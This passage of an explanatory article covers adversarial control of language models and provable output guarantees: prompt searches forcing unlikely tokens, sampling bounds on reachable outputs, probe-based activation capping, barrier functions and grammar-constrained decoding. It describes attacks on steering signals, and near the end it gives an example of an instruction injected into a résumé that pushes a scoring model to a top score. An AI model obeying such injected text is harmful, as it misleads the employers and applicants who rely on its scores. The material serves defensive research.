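The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the protected route from that of early training, because the ordinary model never received the control features during pretraining. Pretraining a model with the same features as tokens in its text would show how much of the benefit comes from keeping text out of the encoder and how much comes from training with the signal, which lasted 250,000 steps for the larger model. The fine-tuned Pythia model can't be used to separate these effects because it received its signals only after pretraining.

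The matched models also differed in general ability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the version with the control channel scored 20.8% and the ordinary model scored 30.0%. On a programming test, the version with the control channel solved 1.2% of the problems and the ordinary model solved 10.4%. The MMLU gap was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% and the Pythia model scored 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower score to repeating its training data nearly ten times. That can't fully explain the result at 400 million parameters, where the ordinary model also trained repeatedly on the same documents. Dividing the parameters between an encoder and a decoder leaves fewer for the text, which may explain part of the gap.

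### Who judged the replies, and what they asked for

This evidence comes from a single preprint about small models, with attacks on 50 concepts and ten instructions for each. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, scored the replies. In a check on 150 replies, its concept score matched a human's exactly 60% of the time, and two humans matched each other 54% of the time. It therefore judges whether a concept is present about as consistently as a person does, and scoring errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as those between MANCELLE-3B and ordinary prompts. Its fluency scores were less reliable, agreeing with people's 42% of the time, while people agreed with one another 59% of the time. This matters because the definition of a broken concept depends on fluency.

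The requested concepts were mostly subjects such as rental services or loans, and the attacks targeted only signals meant to add content to the reply. A rule against revealing private data has to keep content out, so a model that keeps mentioning loans under attack might still break it.

Castillo and colleagues tested steering away from a concept without an attacker. Reversing the signal for the concept worked well, reducing the concept with less loss of fluency than the other methods. Describing in words what to avoid made the replies contain more of it, apparently because the network that converts descriptions into features recognised the concept but not the negation.

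## Guarantees that can be stated and checked

A failed attack on a signal shows only that one search did not find a way to defeat it. A stronger guarantee has to state which outputs are possible, from which contexts and with which inputs. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, has exact definitions for this.

### Reachable and controllable sets

Suppose a conversation starts from a context $x_0$, and at each turn someone supplies an input $u$ from a set $U$ of allowed inputs. After $t$ turns, a measuring tool turns the model's reply into a value $y_t$, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, define the reachable set as

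$$R_t(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in U \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}.$$

The controllable set is the overlap of these sets across all starting contexts:

$$C_t = \bigcap_{x_0} R_t(x_0).$$

If users can get replies of one to six words in one context and four to nine words in another, the controllable set for these two contexts is four, five and six words. A single unusual context can make this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues also define an $\alpha$-controllable set, the values reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of contexts. They allow a tolerance too, because a model can write only finitely many texts of a given length and may never produce one with a formality of exactly one third.

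These definitions also apply to unwanted outputs. To rule out a set $B$ of outputs, a developer can treat the adversary's text as the input $u$ and the developer's own instructions as part of the context, then show that no reachable set contains anything in $B$. This requires a proof that covers every allowed input, whereas a single working input proves that an output is reachable.

### Unlikely tokens and short prompts

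Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for short prompts that make a language model produce a chosen next token. They put up to ten tokens in front of each Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens and checked whether the chosen token became the most likely continuation. They tested Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B.

When the target was the word that actually came next in the passage, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time for every model. When the target was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from Falcon 7B's whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely, the search still succeeded for 46% of them, and the prompt length it needed was almost unrelated to the token's original rank. Adding four or fewer tokens was enough to make some of the least likely tokens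 the most likely.

A low probability doesn't exclude an output, because it applies only to one particular context. Adding four tokens creates a different context, in which the same output may be more likely.

The failed searches don't show that the other 54% of targets are unreachable, since they covered only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues also tested only a single output token and prompts placed before the fixed text. They did not test prompts placed after it, such as a user's message that follows a developer's system message.

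They do prove that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a single attention layer. Without any added tokens, the layer's output at some position has a part of length $r$ at right angles to the desired output. The added tokens have to cancel this part. Each of them can contribute at most an amount $\gamma$, which depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the largest vectors the prompt may contain. With $k$ added tokens, the desired output is unreachable if

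$$r > k\gamma.$$

If $r = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, six tokens can cancel at most 1.8, so no six-token prompt works. Seven tokens could cancel up to 2.1, so the theorem doesn't determine whether a seven-token prompt works. This guarantee covers all prompts of a given length, but it concerns only one exact vector in one layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and many different final vectors lead to the same token, so proving that no prompt can produce that vector doesn't prove that the model can't produce a particular text.

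Theory about whole models suggests that an adversary has more control. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. They argue that a prompt can steer a well-trained model to any meaning, though possibly with small probability.

### How many samples are enough

Cheng and colleagues replace the search with random sampling. The developer chooses a distribution of inputs and a distribution of starting contexts, then sorts the measured values into $N$ bins. A bin counts as reachable from a context if random inputs produce a value in it with probability at least $p$.

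The first bound gives the number of samples for one context. If a bin has probability at least $p$, the chance that $m$ independent samples all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bins is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

The first term appears because $m$ samples can fill at most $m$ bins. The formula does not depend on the model's size, its design or the number of turns.

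The second bound gives the number of contexts. The developer samples $k$ of them, estimates the reachable set of each one, and keeps only the bins that appear in every estimate. A bin that is reachable from less than a share $1-\alpha$ of contexts should pass this test with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. Cheng and colleagues derive the condition

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

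where $\varepsilon$ limits the error from wrongly kept bins and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit.

Take ten bins with $p = 0.05$ and an error chance of $\delta = 0.001$ per context. The first formula gives $\log(0.0001)/\log(0.95) \approx 179.6$, so the developer needs 180 samples from each context. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the second gives $\log(0.0025)/\log(0.9) \approx 56.9$, or 57 contexts. That makes 10,260 samples in all, and the overall confidence is

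$$(1 - 0.05)(1 - 0.001)^{57} \approx 0.90.$$

The chance of error per context has to be this small because errors accumulate across contexts. With $\delta = 0.05$, each context would need only 104 samples, but the formula would guarantee complete estimates for all 57 contexts with a probability of about 5%.

Cheng and colleagues checked the first bound on Gemma 3 4B by repeating the procedure 200 times. With the recommended 104 samples, the estimate was complete at least as often as the bound guarantees, and about 40 samples would have been enough.

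The second bound is less secure because its proof treats each estimated set as exact. The first bound ensures only that no frequent bin is missing, so an estimate can also include bins rarer than $p$. Suppose random inputs produce some bin 6% of the time from half of the contexts and 4% of the time from the other half. With $p = 0.05$, the bin is reachable from only half of the contexts, but with 180 samples each, it would appear in the estimated sets for all 57 sampled contexts about 98% of the time. The stated confidence may therefore not hold for bins near the threshold, although every bin the procedure keeps did occur at least once from every sampled context.

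The procedure can also be too strict, because it removes a bin that fails to appear from even one tested context. A bin that appears readily from 95% of contexts and never from the rest belongs to the $\alpha$-controllable set for $\alpha = 0.1$, but it has only about a 5% chance of remaining after 57 contexts. When the procedure classifies a model as not fully controllable, the missing values may still be reachable from nearly all contexts.

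### Reaching a level and getting the level requested

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked language models for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. A classifier scored the reply's formality from 0 to 1. If the score missed the requested level, the model received an automatic message with both numbers, a note that the reply was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again. This continued for up to five turns. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting contexts.

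Without examples in the prompt, none of the three small models tested reached every level of formality from all the sampled openings. With five examples of different formality, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B did not.

A model is fully controllable if every level has some request that produces it, even if that request asks for a different level. For example, a model that answered every request for formality $u$ with a story of formality $1-u$ would be fully controllable. Qwen3 4B came fairly close to the levels requested, with a median error of 0.09, but feedback did not always help. When the researchers asked for 96% formality, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" and then close variations on it. All of them scored above 99%, even though the researchers told it each time that its last answer had been too formal.

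Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but a 14-billion-parameter version, prompted without examples, still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.33 expected from choosing levels at random.

A model can score well on average and still not be fully controllable. In an easier task, SmolLM3 was asked for an odd or an even number and usually gave the right kind. It still failed the controllability test, which means that from at least one opening, the samples never included one of the two kinds.

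The researchers also asked image generators for up to 20 objects of one kind on a white background. The best generator, FLUX-s, drew more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was about 3.5 objects. An automatic detector counted the objects, so some of the errors may be the detector's. For colour saturation, two generators met the definition of controllable because they covered the whole range from grey to vivid, even though the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

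### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Cheng and colleagues state that the sampling bounds hold only for the input distribution, context distribution and measuring tool that the developer chose. If that tool is a classifier that mistakes old-fashioned slang for formal language, the guarantee covers its mistaken scores.

Within those limits, a developer can use the first bound to argue that an output is rare. For attributes that would need too many bins, Cheng and colleagues suggest using two, such as safe and unsafe. With $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 3,688 samples. If none of them is unsafe, the developer can say with 95% confidence that these inputs produce an unsafe reply in this context less than one time in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples per context.

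A bound estimated from sampled inputs is useful evidence about ordinary users, provided that the samples resemble what they write. It doesn't cover an adversary, who chooses inputs deliberately. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ prompts of four tokens. If only one of them makes the model produce a particular word, millions of random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a search like the one by Bhargava and colleagues may find it. A developer could instead sample prompts from an attack program. The bound would then apply to prompts from that program, and a better attack would need a new test.

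### Keeping a probe's score within a limit

A guarantee can cover every input if it concerns something simpler than text. Two of the researchers behind *GenCtrl*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, give such a guarantee for the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from a model's activations. They trained a probe at each layer to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. If $w$ is the probe's direction, its score for an activation $h$ is a probability with log-odds $w \cdot h$. When the score exceeds a chosen limit $q$, the program makes the smallest change that brings it back:

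$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (2, 0)$ and $h = (3, 5)$, the log-odds are 6 and the score is 99.8%. To meet a limit of 10%, the log-odds must fall to about −2.2, so the program moves the activation to $(-1.1, 5)$. It doesn't change activations that already score below the limit. The method resembles activation capping, but the developer sets the limit as a probability. A similar formula enforces a minimum score, so the same probe can also strengthen a trait.

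The correction holds algebraically for any activation, so no prompt, even a hostile one, can push the corrected score above 10%. But the guarantee covers only the probe's score, which is an imperfect measure of the trait. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and a little over 80% for negative sentiment. Stricter limits steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative replies, but even the most extreme settings did not eliminate them. In the example, the second entry is still 5 after the correction, and later layers may pick up the trait from it.

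According to Cheng and Amo Alonso, control of the activations would carry over to the text if the probe were correct at every activation the model can reach. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice.

Researchers tested how far the probes transfer by steering models from English into Spanish. The training data were English and Spanish sentences from news, travel guides and books. The table shows the average probability, as estimated by a separate language classifier, that a reply was in Spanish.

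| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The algebra is the same in every row, so the bound on the probe's score holds whether Gemma replied in Spanish or failed to. Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead, and training a probe only on English and Spanish does not require it to distinguish Spanish from French. The low scores for code are harder to interpret, because programming languages use English keywords even when the comments are in Spanish.

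### Curved boundaries

A straight boundary may be a poor fit for a property such as harmfulness. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains small neural networks that give each activation a number $b(h)$, positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the other. These networks serve as control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots out of dangerous areas. Soatto and colleagues had already compared steering a chatbot away from undesirable states to steering a robot around obstacles.

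A barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the boundary:

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b(h).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value may fall at a rate of at most 1 when $b = 2$, but at most 0.1 when $b = 0.2$. A system that starts on the safe side slows down as it nears the boundary and never crosses it. Several barriers, for example one for violence and one for privacy, can be merged into

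$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_i e^{-\kappa\, b_i(h)},$$

which is positive only if every $b_i$ is positive. The merged barrier errs on the strict side. With $\kappa = 1$ and two barriers at 0.5, it equals about −0.19, so the program would intervene although the activation satisfies both.

Tran and colleagues report that the method substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four model families, while largely preserving scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. They say the guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended property. This condition is demanding because each training label applies to a whole reply, so every token position in an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, even in a harmless opening sentence.

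The guarantee also relies on a theorem about smooth motion, but a language model's activations jump from one token to the next. The program estimates the effect of a correction from the boundary function's slope at a single point, and a large jump can make this estimate wrong. Suppose the safe region runs from −1 to 1, with $b(h) = 1 - h^2$, and the activation jumps from 0 to 3. At 3, $b = -8$ and the slope is −6. With $\alpha = 1$, the method's formula allows a step of at most $-8/6$ from the previous position, which puts the activation at −1.33, outside the safe region on the other side. Tran and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the approximation is accurate over each step.

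### Removing tokens that break a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that a finished output is one of a set of allowed strings, such as valid database entries. A developer defines this set by writing rules called a formal grammar. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could continue the text towards an allowed string. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The model then picks the next token from those that remain.

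For this guarantee, $X$ contains every possible input, $B$ contains every string that breaks the grammar, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The guarantee requires no samples or assumptions about the network, because the program acts after the network has computed its scores. The program must be correct, and any length limit must be high enough for the model to finish, because a lower one can cut off a valid entry halfway.

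The guarantee covers the form of a reply but not its meaning. Suppose a grammar allows only the replies "Yes." and "No." to a customer who asks for a refund. Without the grammar, the model would start with "Yes" 90% of the time, but 99% of those replies would continue with a comma and a condition, such as "but only with a receipt". The other 10% of its replies would be a plain "No." Because the grammar forbids the comma, every conditional yes becomes an unconditional one, and customers see "Yes." 90% of the time. Without the grammar, only about 8% of the replies that fit the allowed form would be "Yes."

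An adversary can exploit the same freedom. If a company restricts its résumé-scoring model to whole numbers from 1 to 10, no text in a résumé can make it output anything else, but an instruction injected into the résumé can still make it output 10.
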